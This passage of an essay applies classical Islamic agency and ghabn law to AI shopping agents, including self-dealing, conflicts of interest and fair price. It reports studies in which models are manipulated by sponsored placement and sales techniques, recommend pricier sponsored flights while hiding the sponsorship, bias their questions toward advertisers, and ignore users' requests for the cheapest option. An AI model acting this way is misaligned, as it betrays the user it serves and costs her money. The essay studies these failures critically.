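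AAOIFI's Standard 23, in the text that IM Research reproduces, lets an agent deal with his parents and grown children unless the deal involves injustice or favouritism. He needs the principal's consent to deal with his wife or a relative under his guardianship. The next clause forbids him to deal with himself, a child under his guardianship, or his partner in the same contract, so the two clauses aren't quite consistent about young children. A company's nearest equivalents to relatives are its parent company and subsidiaries. A wholly owned subsidiary is more like the agent himself than a grown son, because its profits go to the same owners.

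The schools disagree about whether consent can make self-dealing valid. Hanafis generally say it can't, because one person still can't be both parties to a contract, and the dominant Shafi'i opinion is the same. Malikis and Hanbalis generally let an agent buy his principal's goods if the principal permits it. AAOIFI took the stricter view, as it did when it barred agents from acting for both parties.

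### A bank that sells to itself

Islamic banks have found the strict rule inconvenient, and some regulators have relaxed it. Maybank's *Issue on Wakil Transacts with Himself* reproduces a 2013 ruling by the Shariah Advisory Council of Malaysia's central bank on deposits based on the commodity sales called *tawarruq*.

Suppose a customer deposits 10,000 ringgit. Acting as her agent, the bank spends the money on palm oil. Still acting as her agent, it sells the palm oil to itself for 10,400 ringgit, payable in a year. The bank can now sell the oil for cash, and it owes the customer a sum that looks very much like a deposit with 4% interest.

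The council allowed this if the bank carries out the steps in the right order and notifies the customer after the purchase and again after the sale. If the bank sells some time after receiving her money but calculates her profit from the day the money arrived, it must also tell her the selling price. The notices can take any form customary in business, as long as documents support them.

Two other opinions on Maybank's page, one from scholars at the Dallah al-Barakah group and one from Shaykh Sulayman al-Mani', set a more useful condition. They allow an agent to buy the principal's goods if the principal fixed the price beforehand. Al-Mani' argues that the principal makes the offer by naming the price and the agent only accepts it, so the agent isn't on both sides of the contract. This answers the formal objection and most of the practical one, since an agent with no say over the price can't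 lower it for his own benefit.

Ahmad and Khan are among the critics who find such arrangements artificial. They accept that most jurists in all four schools permit tawarruq when the two sales are really separate. But they argue that once the same party is both agent and counterparty, the deal starts to resemble a loan at interest, since someone receives money now and owes a larger sum later. They add that computers in the international commodity markets conclude thousands of these contracts within minutes, often changing only the entries and delivering nothing. They want banks to appoint an independent third party as agent, which would cost slightly more.

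The Malaysian ruling is a poor precedent for shopping software, even for someone who finds it persuasive. The laptop buyer cares which laptop she gets, whereas the bank's customer doesn't care which palm oil the bank buys, because nobody in that arrangement intends to keep it. Her $1,000 limit isn't a fixed price, and even a fixed price would leave an agent free to sell her his worst machine. Notices would add little, because an operator's software could send "we have bought your laptop" and "we have sold you our laptop" within the same second.

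### Shops with agents, and agents paid by shops

Amazon sells goods from its own stock and also runs Alexa for Shopping. If its software chose one of Amazon's own laptops for a customer and paid without asking her, Article 1488 would invalidate the sale, assuming that Amazon is her agent. The automatic order for headphones at 30% off is a stronger form of al-Mani's exception, because the customer has fixed both the product and the price. A laptop that she approves on screen also passes the formal test, because she accepts Amazon's offer herself, but the advice that led her to it still came from the seller.

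Some evidence suggests that a store's choice differs from a more independent one. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon's BuyBox algorithm picks the default offer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compares the BuyBox's picks with those of language models choosing among the same offers. The models gave more weight to ratings and price, while the BuyBox heavily favoured goods that Amazon sells or ships. Fast delivery may justify some of that preference, so the difference alone doesn't prove that buyers are worse off.

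A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale has a conflict of interest even when it doesn't own the goods. According to *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a shopper who wants cheap headphones can put a price cap in her search, but the site may try to work out what she really had in mind. A human agent who did that would be using his principal's confidence against her.

Meta's plan to charge sellers for Muse raises a different problem. Taking a seller's money isn't quite the same as representing him, and Islamic law has long recognised the *dallal* or *simsar*, a broker who brings buyer and seller together. But Ahmad and Khan say an agent must avoid bribes and secret profits, and must not benefit personally without his principal's permission. An operator could therefore act openly as a broker and promise the user only an introduction. If it undertakes to choose for her, it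 needs her permission to take the seller's money, and even then AAOIFI would not let it conclude the sale on behalf of both user and seller.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a cleaner separation, in which merchants run their own, openly commercial agents and the buyer's assistant has no reason to protect any merchant's revenue. The assistant is doing its job when it tells a user that nothing on sale meets her needs, even if the merchant sees it as a bad salesman. It is less clear who would pay for such an assistant.

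### What steers an AI shopper

Software can favour a seller without being instructed to. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 random versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. Across these versions, they shuffled the products' positions, slightly varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". They then prompted Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something suitable for a typical person.

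To separate the influences, they gave each listing a score, $U$, that adds up the effects of its position, labels, price and reviews. The probability that the model buys listing $j$ is then

$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

so adding to a listing's score multiplies its odds. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Sponsored" label changed the score by −0.135, which multiplies the odds by about 0.87. A listing that the model would have bought 10% of the time falls to 8.9%. The other two models penalised the label slightly more.

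Position mattered far more. All three models favoured the top row, though their column preferences differed. A seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and could raise it by 17% with Gemini. The shop's own "Overall Pick" label also had a large effect, raising a listing's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A shop that wants to promote its own stock would therefore do better to label it "Overall Pick" than to label it as advertising.

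The models still showed position bias when told to ignore position, and when a plain ranked list of data replaced the web page, so the cause isn't just how they read a screen. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. *LLM Biases* (2026) treats position and popularity biases as intrinsic to this kind of model, which would explain why they appear when no operator has asked for them.

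Those models are now more than a year old, and the shop had only eight products on one page. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on nine imitation marketplaces where the software had to search, compare and place an order. In each of the 52 tasks, exactly one product met every requirement and was best on every stated preference. The researchers ran each task twice with the same goods, prices and facts, once on a neutral site and once on a site that used eight common sales techniques to push other products. Across five model families, the software bought the best product in 78.6% of runs on the neutral sites and in 17.3% of runs on the sites that used the sales techniques.

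The researchers then tested one technique at a time, using GPT-5.6-Sol at a low reasoning setting. The model found the right product in every run on the neutral general store, in 75% of runs with only a biased search ranking, and in 63.3% with only sponsored placement. In another test, they moved a single inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, the model looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, it looked at the product in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

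This is consistent with the finding that models are less likely to choose products labeled "Sponsored". In the earlier experiment, the label was assigned at random, independently of position. In a real shop, the advertiser pays mainly for position, which gains him far more sales than the label loses him.

Raising GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning setting from low to high improved its result from 51.7% to 90% on the same store with all eight techniques active. But with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, its result fell from 90% on the neutral site to zero in 50 runs on the biased one, even at the high setting. In each of those 50 runs, it bought an acceptable product from the first page. The design is severe, because the favoured products never included the best one, whereas a real advertiser sometimes has the best laptop. The experiment measures what happens when the interests of the shop and the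 buyer conflict, but not how often they do.

Li and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They made the software write down the user's objective before browsing and check its decision against that objective before buying, which raised the result on the large store from zero to 80%. An operator that sells no advertising has good reason to adopt this procedure, but one that sells the top slot would be spending money to make that slot less valuable.

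### When the operator has a sponsor

In those experiments the shop did the steering. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied a more direct conflict, in which the company that runs the assistant earns the commission. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with instructions suggesting that the models favour certain airlines. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

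Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20%, the models responded less consistently to its size than to how the purchase would affect the customer. The suggestion to favour the sponsor changed their behaviour much more than the amount of money at stake did.

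In another test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time and the price about 21% of the time. Yet the researchers detected no false statements about the flights.

An honest operator might naturally add an instruction to serve only the customer. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often but did not stop, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. An instruction from the user may work better. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a user request of thirty tokens (the word fragments that models read) removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. This helps users who read the answers and know what to ask,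 but it is less useful to those who leave the software to shop on its own.

People don't reliably resist this kind of steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites earlier randomised evidence that persuasion in conversation changes people's choices of sponsored products. The user's approval at checkout is therefore a weak safeguard against a biased agent that has been talking to her.

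Bias can also enter before any recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes a simulated shopping assistant in which sponsorship affects only the choice of questions. If the sponsored laptop has an excellent battery, the assistant asks how important battery life is. The user truthfully says that it matters, but the assistant doesn't ask about the screen, which matters more to her. The part of the system that recommends a laptop has no information about the sponsor, but it relies on her answers and so recommends the wrong one. An operator could still honestly say that advertisers have no influence on its recommendations.

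Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI began putting advertisements into ChatGPT in 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that advertising becomes more valuable as the model becomes more capable, because a model that better understands what a user needs can better match her with advertisers. A sponsor would pay to use the same information that she gives her agent to help it choose well.

### The same model on both sides

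Suppose a student lists her laptop through a selling app, and a buyer's app makes an offer for it. Both apps run on the same trained model. AAOIFI forbids an agent to act for both parties, so this arrangement would break the rule if the two running copies of the model count as one agent.

Having copies of the same model act for both buyer and seller is arguably a conflict of interest. The copies have the same parameters and therefore the same habits, so each could predict fairly well how the other would respond to an offer. If the model tends to give in to a certain argument, both copies have that weakness, and whichever side uses the argument first will gain by it. No two human brokers are this alike, and a principal would reasonably be uneasy to learn that the other side had hired an exact copy of her own agent.

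The two copies can be argued to be separate agents because they have different information and opposite instructions. One knows the buyer's limit of $1,000 and the other knows the seller's minimum of $820. If the operator keeps their records apart, neither can see the other's figure. The copies may use similar methods, but so may two brothers whose father trained them in the same trade, and they are still two agents.

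Counting copies gives the wrong answer in some cases. An agent is prohibited from acting for both sides because its duties would conflict and it may know both parties' limits. When an operator's system does the choosing, the operator is the agent, so a company that runs both apps acts for both sides, even if it uses a different model for each. It writes both sets of instructions and can read both limits. If it earns money only when a sale goes through, it gains from a sale at any price between $820 and $1,000 and has no reason to prefer one price over another. Separate records reduce the danger, but the same company is still in charge of keeping them separate.

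If two unrelated companies license the same model, they are legally two agents, each with its own customer and its own money to lose. They still share the model's weaknesses, like two buyers relying on the same faulty price guide. This could do harm, especially if the model's developer also sells goods or takes commission, but a ban on one agent acting for both sides would not address it.

One operator can also have two customers who want the same item. Under Article 1487 of the Mejelle, if two people separately appoint the same agent to buy an item, it belongs to whichever of them he meant to buy it for. Intention is hard to prove even with a human agent. With software, the closest equivalent is the order record, and an operator could decide to give the best bargains to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It would be fairer to publish a rule, such as giving the item to whoever asked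 first.

### A duty of loyalty for software

American agency law states the principle behind these prohibitions more generally as a duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put his principal's interests before his own in everything connected with the job. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the duty partly makes up for incomplete instructions, since no principal can list everything she doesn't want her agent to do. A disloyal agent can lose his pay and owe punitive damages.

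Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, looked for an equivalent in computer science and found none. In the standard textbook account, a programmer specifies an objective and the agent picks the action it expects will best achieve that objective. The account covers objectives that are hard to specify in some detail, but it doesn't cover agents with divided interests. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl argue that they should also train them to be loyal.

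The flight experiment supports them. The models told no detectable lies about the flights, and an expensive ticket is not the kind of harm that safety training is meant to prevent. The models were also helpful, if helping the booking company counts, and their only failure was in not acting for the customer as an agent should.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt also draws on agency law in *Governing AI Agents* to identify problems with AI agents, including loyalty. But he concludes that the law's usual methods of controlling human agents have no simple counterpart for software, and he recommends broader principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Desai and Riedl object that these principles are too loose for engineers to build to. They prefer to use agency law to specify which harms software should avoid. They would not call the software a legal agent, because they fear that doing so would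 help companies escape responsibility. They cite *AI Loyalty*, a 2020 paper by Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues, as an early attempt to connect the duty of loyalty with software design.

Training alone is a weak safeguard because the operator decides what loyalty the model learns and then writes its instructions. A company that earns $47 when the user buys the $940 laptop would have to build software that forgoes that money. Kolt's emphasis on liability is more useful here because liability gives the company a reason to build such software. The classical rule similarly takes the sale away from an agent who dealt with himself, so it doesn't depend on his being loyal.

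### What consent cures, and what it doesn't

Consent works best when the conflict can be stated as a fact. A user who is told "We own this shop" or "This seller pays us 5%" knows what to be careful about, and she can look elsewhere or ask for a comparison. In the Maliki and Hanbali view, her permission would then validate even a purchase from the operator's own stock. Under AAOIFI's standard it would not, but the operator could stop acting as her agent and offer her the goods as an ordinary seller.

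Disclosure is less useful when the harm lies in what a user doesn't see. From a "Sponsored" label on the $940 laptop, she can't learn that the $780 one is on page four, or that the assistant never asked the question about the screen. A general clause in the terms of service permitting the operator to have commercial relationships with sellers is weaker still, because she has no way to judge what she has agreed to without knowing which sellers are involved, how much they pay or what changes as a result.

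An operator may not know that training has taught its model to prefer the operator's own brand, so it may have nothing to disclose. Some learned biases don't favour anybody. When Li and colleagues asked for products with two equally important qualities, such as low weight and long battery life, GPT-5.6-Sol usually bought whichever product was best on the quality they mentioned first. Similarly, a preference for products in the top row favours no particular seller until someone starts selling places there.

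The classical method bans the agent from dealing with certain parties, such as his son, without requiring proof of favouritism. This works because anyone can find out whether the buyer is his son. A model's preferences have no such outward sign, and an update may change them, so a ban on dealing with named parties will miss them.

An operator can test an AI agent for favoritism more times than a human agent would tolerate. The operator can show the model two identical laptops at the same price, one from the operator's own shop and one from an unrelated seller, swap their positions at random, and count the purchases. A model with no preference should pick each about half the time. Some 800 trials would usually be enough to detect a preference as small as 55 to 45, and the operator could run them in an afternoon and repeat them after every update. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers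 post such results on public dashboards, showing how each model responds to position, price and endorsements.

Tests find only the preferences that testers look for, and a model may behave differently in a real shop. But an operator that has never tested its model can say it didn't know the software favoured the operator's own laptops, and a court would have to decide whether it should have known. Once the operator has test results showing the preference, it can correct the model or tell the user. If it does neither, it is knowingly giving the user an agent that favours the operator's goods.

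## Judging the price the agent obtained

An agent who is loyal and charges a known fee can still pay too much. Jurists call the gap between a thing's price and its fair value *ghabn*. They tolerate a small gap because nobody can value goods exactly, but if the gap is large, the agent can end up owning the goods himself. To apply this rule to software, a court needs a market price to measure the gap against and a way to tell whether the gap is small or large.

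### Minor and gross ghabn

Articles 153 and 154 of the Mejelle, the *Ottoman Civil Code*, define the price as whatever the two sides agree and the value as what the article is really worth. The gap between them is called ghabn. The English version translates this as "misrepresentation", which suggests that somebody lied, but ghabn can come from an honest mistake. It can also hurt the seller. Qadi Iyad, a twelfth-century Maliki jurist, defined it as taking someone's goods for less than their value.

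*The Effect of Ghubn in Islamic Sales Contracts*, published by Jordan's fatwa department, gives his definition and two ways of recognising gross ghabn. Al-Fayyumi, a medieval lexicographer, asked whether the excess goes beyond what is customary. Ibn Abidin, a nineteenth-century Hanafi, asked whether the price falls outside the range of valuers' estimates. Under Ibn Abidin's test, if three dealers value a used laptop at $850, $900 and $950, a buyer who pays $940 has suffered only minor ghabn, because one competent dealer would have thought the price fair. A buyer who pays $960 has suffered gross ghabn.

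Article 165 of the Mejelle uses fixed fractions instead. Ghabn counts as gross starting at one twentieth for merchandise, one tenth for animals and one fifth for real property. The article gives no reason for the differences, but presumably a horse is harder to value than a roll of cloth, and a house harder still. A used laptop is merchandise, so its threshold is one twentieth, but in some ways it is more like a horse, because its value depends on age, past treatment and wear that a buyer can't easily see.

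Fixed fractions suit software because a program can check a price against them before paying. Ibn Abidin's test adapts better to different goods, since dealers' valuations vary more for a five-year-old laptop than for a sealed new one.

### When the principal names no price

Under Article 1482 of the Mejelle, a buying agent who was given no price may pay the estimated value or slightly more. If the overpayment (ghabn) is gross, the purchase doesn't bind the principal and the goods belong to the agent. The agent may not overpay even slightly for goods with a fixed price, such as bread and meat. A new laptop that every shop sells for $899 is close to a fixed-price good, but a used laptop isn't.

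Selling agents have far more freedom over price than buying agents. Article 1494 lets an agent with absolute power to sell accept any price, "whether great or small". If a user told an app to sell her old laptop without naming a price, and it took $150 for a machine worth $400, the sale would stand. The jurists may have watched buying agents more closely because an agent who makes a bad purchase for himself can pretend he made it for his principal. A selling agent has no such opportunity, since everyone knows the goods belong to the principal. But the rule leaves an owner unprotected from a low price if her agent is simply bad at selling.

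AAOIFI's Standard 23, in the text that IM Research reproduces, bars an agent with absolute authority from buying above the market price or selling below it. The clause mentions no margin. Read strictly, it would make an agent answer for missing the market price by a single dollar, which is unworkable for used goods that have no exact market price. The clause makes more sense if "market price" means the range in which similar laptops sell.

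### The buyer's claim against the seller

Besides the agent's duty to his principal, AAOIFI's Standard 48, issued in 2011, gives an overcharged buyer a right against the seller. According to the text in IM Research's *Options to Terminate Due to Breach of Trust (Trust-Based Options)*, the buyer may cancel if she paid more than the highest estimate that experts in the market would give and valuers consider the excess gross by commercial custom. She must not have known about the overcharge when she bought.

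One of the standard's examples is the *mustarsil*, a buyer who doesn't haggle because he trusts the seller not to overcharge him. A user who leaves the haggling to an app is trusting the app rather than the seller, so she isn't quite a *mustarsil*. She might be one if the same company runs both the app and the shop.

The overcharged buyer can cancel the sale or keep the laptop at full price, and she gets a partial refund only if the seller agrees to one. She loses the right to cancel if the laptop is destroyed or becomes defective, or if she discovers the overcharge and then sells the laptop or does nothing.

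The Mejelle protects buyers less. Under Articles 356 and 357, an ordinary buyer can cancel for gross ghabn only if she shows that the seller deceived her. But a sale of property belonging to orphans, pious foundations or the Treasury is invalid if the ghabn is gross, even without deceit. *Unfairness Provisions in the Saudi Civil Transactions Law* (2025) reports that most jurists likewise refuse an option to cancel for ghabn alone, apart from exceptional cases, and that Saudi Arabia's new code follows the majority.

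### Four tests for a $900 laptop

The table shows how these tests apply to a laptop worth $900, which dealers value at $850 to $950. In this example, the user named no price.

| Test | Prices it accepts | Result of paying more |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 23, read strictly | Up to $900 | The agent has breached his duty |
| Mejelle, one twentieth | Below $945 | The laptop belongs to the agent |
| Ibn Abidin's valuers | Up to $950 | The laptop belongs to the agent, if this test defines gross ghabn |
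| Standard 48 | Up to $950, or more if custom allows | The user may cancel the sale |

Article 165 doesn't state whether the twentieth is a fraction of the value or of the price paid. If it is a fraction of the price, the threshold rises from $945 to about $947. The tests mostly give different results for prices between $900 and $950, where the user has lost at most $50. A price of $990 would count as gross even under the looser threshold for horses, and it fails every test unless custom permits unusually large overpayments.

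### How naming a limit can weaken the protection

Now suppose that the user set a limit of $1,000 and the agent paid $990 for a laptop when similar ones sell for $800. She has paid almost 24% too much. Under Article 1482, the laptop would have belonged to the agent if she had named no price. Because she named one, Article 1479 treats a purchase below it as made for her. Standard 23 doesn't help her either. Its clause on compensation covers only a price above both the market price and the principal's own figure, and its market-price rule appears in a clause about agents who have no such restrictions. On a literal reading, she loses $190 because she set a limit.

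A court could avoid this result by reading "at most $1,000" as a ceiling. The Mejelle's example is an order to buy a certain house for 10,000 piastres, a price the principal is content to pay. A principal who says "at most $1,000" means that she would rather go without the laptop than pay more, and she hopes to pay less. Since contracts are interpreted by their meaning, the agent should still have a duty to buy at a fair price. It would also be odd if an agent with a price limit had more freedom to overpay than an agent without one.

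She could also argue negligence, for which Standard 23 makes even a trustee liable. If a quick search would have found a dozen similar machines at $800, an agent who paid $990 without looking was careless. Carelessness is easier to prove with software than with a human agent if the operator keeps a record of what the software searched.

The buyer's other remedy is to cancel the sale under Standard 48, but the seller may object that she knew the market price because her agent had seen the cheaper listings. The Mejelle treats a buying agent's inspection of goods as the principal's own, so a court might treat the agent's knowledge of prices the same way. If it did, she would lose her claim against the seller, but the same listings would be strong evidence against the operator.

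It would be simpler to write "at most $1,000, and no more than the market price". Few users will think of this, so operators should make it the default.

### A high limit also weakens the bargaining

A generous limit can change the agent's behaviour as well as the user's rights. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers told the buyer to get the lowest price it could and not to reveal its budget unless necessary. Nine models played both roles against one another, using 50 products and five budgets that ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price.

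With a budget at or above the retail price, buyers tended to accept any offer they could afford instead of pushing for a better one. Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the average discount varied by almost nine percentage points between budgets. Part of this difference arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only make a deal at a discount. But the transcripts also show bad bargaining. Sellers asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers told them. The sellers then aimed for that figure even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers paid it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake.

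Some models exceeded the buyer's budget, but only when the budget was below the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 11.8% of cases overall, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

The user with a $1,000 limit in an $800 market is in much the same position as the buyers with the largest budgets. The law may not protect her from overpaying if the price is below $1,000, and the software may stop negotiating once it gets below that limit. An operator could fix the second problem by giving the negotiating component a target price based on recent sales and using the user's limit only as a final check before payment.

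### Taking the first offer

A buyer can get a fair price by comparing sellers as well as by haggling. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which AI assistants bought meals and building work from AI agents representing businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay.

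The researchers scored each purchase as

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is what the order is worth to the customer, $P$ is the price, and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set $V$ at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who gets the right one for $9 gains $11, and one who pays $9 for the wrong meal loses $9.

When Bansal and colleagues gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results reduced the gain further. In one test, going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

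One likely cause is that the assistants usually accepted the first proposal they received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Even GPT-4.1, which had the lowest rate, accepted the first proposal in 60% of the contractor trials and the third in only 13.3%. An agent that behaves like this may pay a fair price by luck, but it has not found out the market price. More recent models may do the same. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that frontier models fixate on the bids they already have and don't look into other trading partners.

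### Stronger and weaker models

Models also differ in how well they haggle. Against a DeepSeek-R1 seller, a DeepSeek-R1 buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price, while a GPT-3.5 buyer got 3.0%. On a $900 laptop, the weaker model would cost its user about $28 more. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a weak buyer loses roughly 2%, but they compared average payments of more than $1.4 million, so that figure mostly reflects property prices.

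Weak sellers did much worse. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it earned 14% less than a DeepSeek-R1 seller did. In these results, the principal who is selling most needs protection from a bad price, but Article 1494 gives her none, so AAOIFI's rule suits AI agents like these better.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had $100 to spend, and an AI agent then traded for them on an office message board without asking for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but employees exchanged goods based on only one run, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant was equally likely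 to get Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less on average than a Haiku buyer, and an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller. The average price was about $20, so the Opus buyer's saving was around 12% of that. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38.

A 12% difference doesn't prove gross ghabn, even though it is more than twice the Mejelle's threshold for merchandise. Second-hand goods traded among colleagues have no established value, and Opus buyers may have paid less than the goods were worth. The $28 difference on the laptop is about 3%, which a court would ignore if the stronger buyer had paid the fair value. Much of the inequality between models therefore passes the tests of ghabn, which require only a tolerable price, even if a better agent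 would have obtained a better one.

The participants did not notice that they were worse off. On a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. These were volunteers trading cheap things with people they knew, and they may have cared little about a few dollars. Still, a right to cancel is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know she overpaid, so the operator would have to show her what comparable laptops sold for.

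Anthropic found that buyers who told their agents to bargain hard paid no less, and that sellers who did so got higher prices mainly because they had asked for more to begin with.

### What newer models have changed

Better models now rarely make the most obvious mistakes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer that knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller that didn't. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group in none.

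The division of the gains still varied, and it depended more on which company made the model than on how capable the model was. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model kept 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' models. Capability did help within one model family, where replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the smaller GPT-5-mini, against the same seller, reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%.

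Liang and Xu told each agent how much it would lose by delay, and this setting explained 90% of the variation in shares that their design could account for. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding about aggressive instructions. An aggressive tone gives the other side no reason to concede, but in this experiment both sides knew how long the other could wait. An operator can therefore make its software a worse bargainer without changing the model, for example by making it hurry to save computing time.

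A larger model doesn't always bargain better, either. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain scored 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller, while a GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.18. The trained model also ended a quarter of its negotiations without a deal, which is fine for someone browsing but less so for a student who needs a laptop by 20 August.

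### When many buyers use one model

All these tests need a market price, which valuers work out from what other people pay. If many of those people use the same model, the way it chooses can affect the price. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that AI agents make more uniform choices than people do, and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), this uniformity gives sellers a single predictable target. A sales trick that works on a model affects everyone who buys through it, whereas human shoppers may not all fall for the same trick.

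Suppose a laptop sells for $800, but sellers can usually persuade a popular AI model to pay $880. After six months, most recorded sales are at $880. Dealers who consult those records value the laptop at $880, so under this test the next user who pays that much has suffered no ghabn. Because the test only catches buyers who pay more than others do, it misses overpayment when most buyers make the same mistake.

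Standard 48's examples of overcharging include collusion between brokers and sellers that pushes prices above "fair market levels", so its drafters evidently thought that a prevailing price could itself be unfair. But software might raise prices without any agreement. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models designed sellers' pricing rules. The more advanced models produced higher prices than most groups of human participants did. Most of the models ended up with rules that started high and then matched rivals' prices. A valuer would see only several independent shops charging similar prices.

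Shared habits need not raise prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses a model by Dai and Koh in which systematic errors by AI buyers change demand in a way that lowers prices, leaving consumers better off even after counting the errors. Markets also adjust when many buyers make the same choice. If every app goes after the same $800 laptop, its price will rise and the next-best one will become the better buy. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents made nearly uniform choices on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's institutions.

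A valuer can still estimate a fair price in such a market, but should check whether buyers using other models, or no model, pay the same. If those buyers pay $800 and the popular model's users pay $880, $800 is better evidence of the laptop's value.

### When sellers set a price for each agent

Sellers may also charge each buyer as much as they think she will pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested how much AI agents reveal about a customer's willingness to pay while shopping for headphones. Some agents received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. Others received a budget and were told to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

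Its estimates rose by a dollar for each extra dollar that the customer was willing to pay with the descriptions, but by only 21 cents with the secret budgets. Removing every personal detail from the first group's conversations barely helped, because the agent's questions still revealed what kind of customer it was shopping for. An agent shopping for a wealthy traveller asks about different features from one shopping for a student. Telling the agent not to reveal a budget can't prevent this, so it may be better for a user to give it a plain list of requirements than to describe her life.

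Sellers have long charged different people different prices, and some of this is reasonable. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), which tests AI merchants that set a separate price for each customer, distinguishes charging more for a different package from charging more because of who the customer is. A seller with a single used laptop has only one package to offer. If the seller quotes $780 to one app and $960 to another in the same hour, a valuer can still place the laptop at around $850, but only if he can see both quotes. That is harder with AI agents, which bargain in private, than in a bazaar, where buyers can overhear one another.

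The operator can see the prices all its customers pay, so it is better informed than most valuers. It could also ask for a second quote without revealing anything about the user. If it has that information and still lets her pay $960, it will struggle to argue that it took proper care.

The user's own agent can also raise what she pays without any seller changing a price. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to imaginary users' profiles and emails and asked them for flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for the same request. The gap was largest with Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights. Larger models were no better in general. In one example, the user wanted the most affordable flight to Chicago, and an agent that had read three emails about her finances recommended a $601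 business-class seat over a $91 economy one.

A test of ghabn would not detect this, because a business-class seat may well be worth $601. The agent was at fault because it ignored the request for the cheapest flight, and some models did so even when explicitly told to find the cheapest option. Blocking the models' access to financial information worked better, reducing the gap on flights to between −$1 and $17.

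## Handling concealed defects

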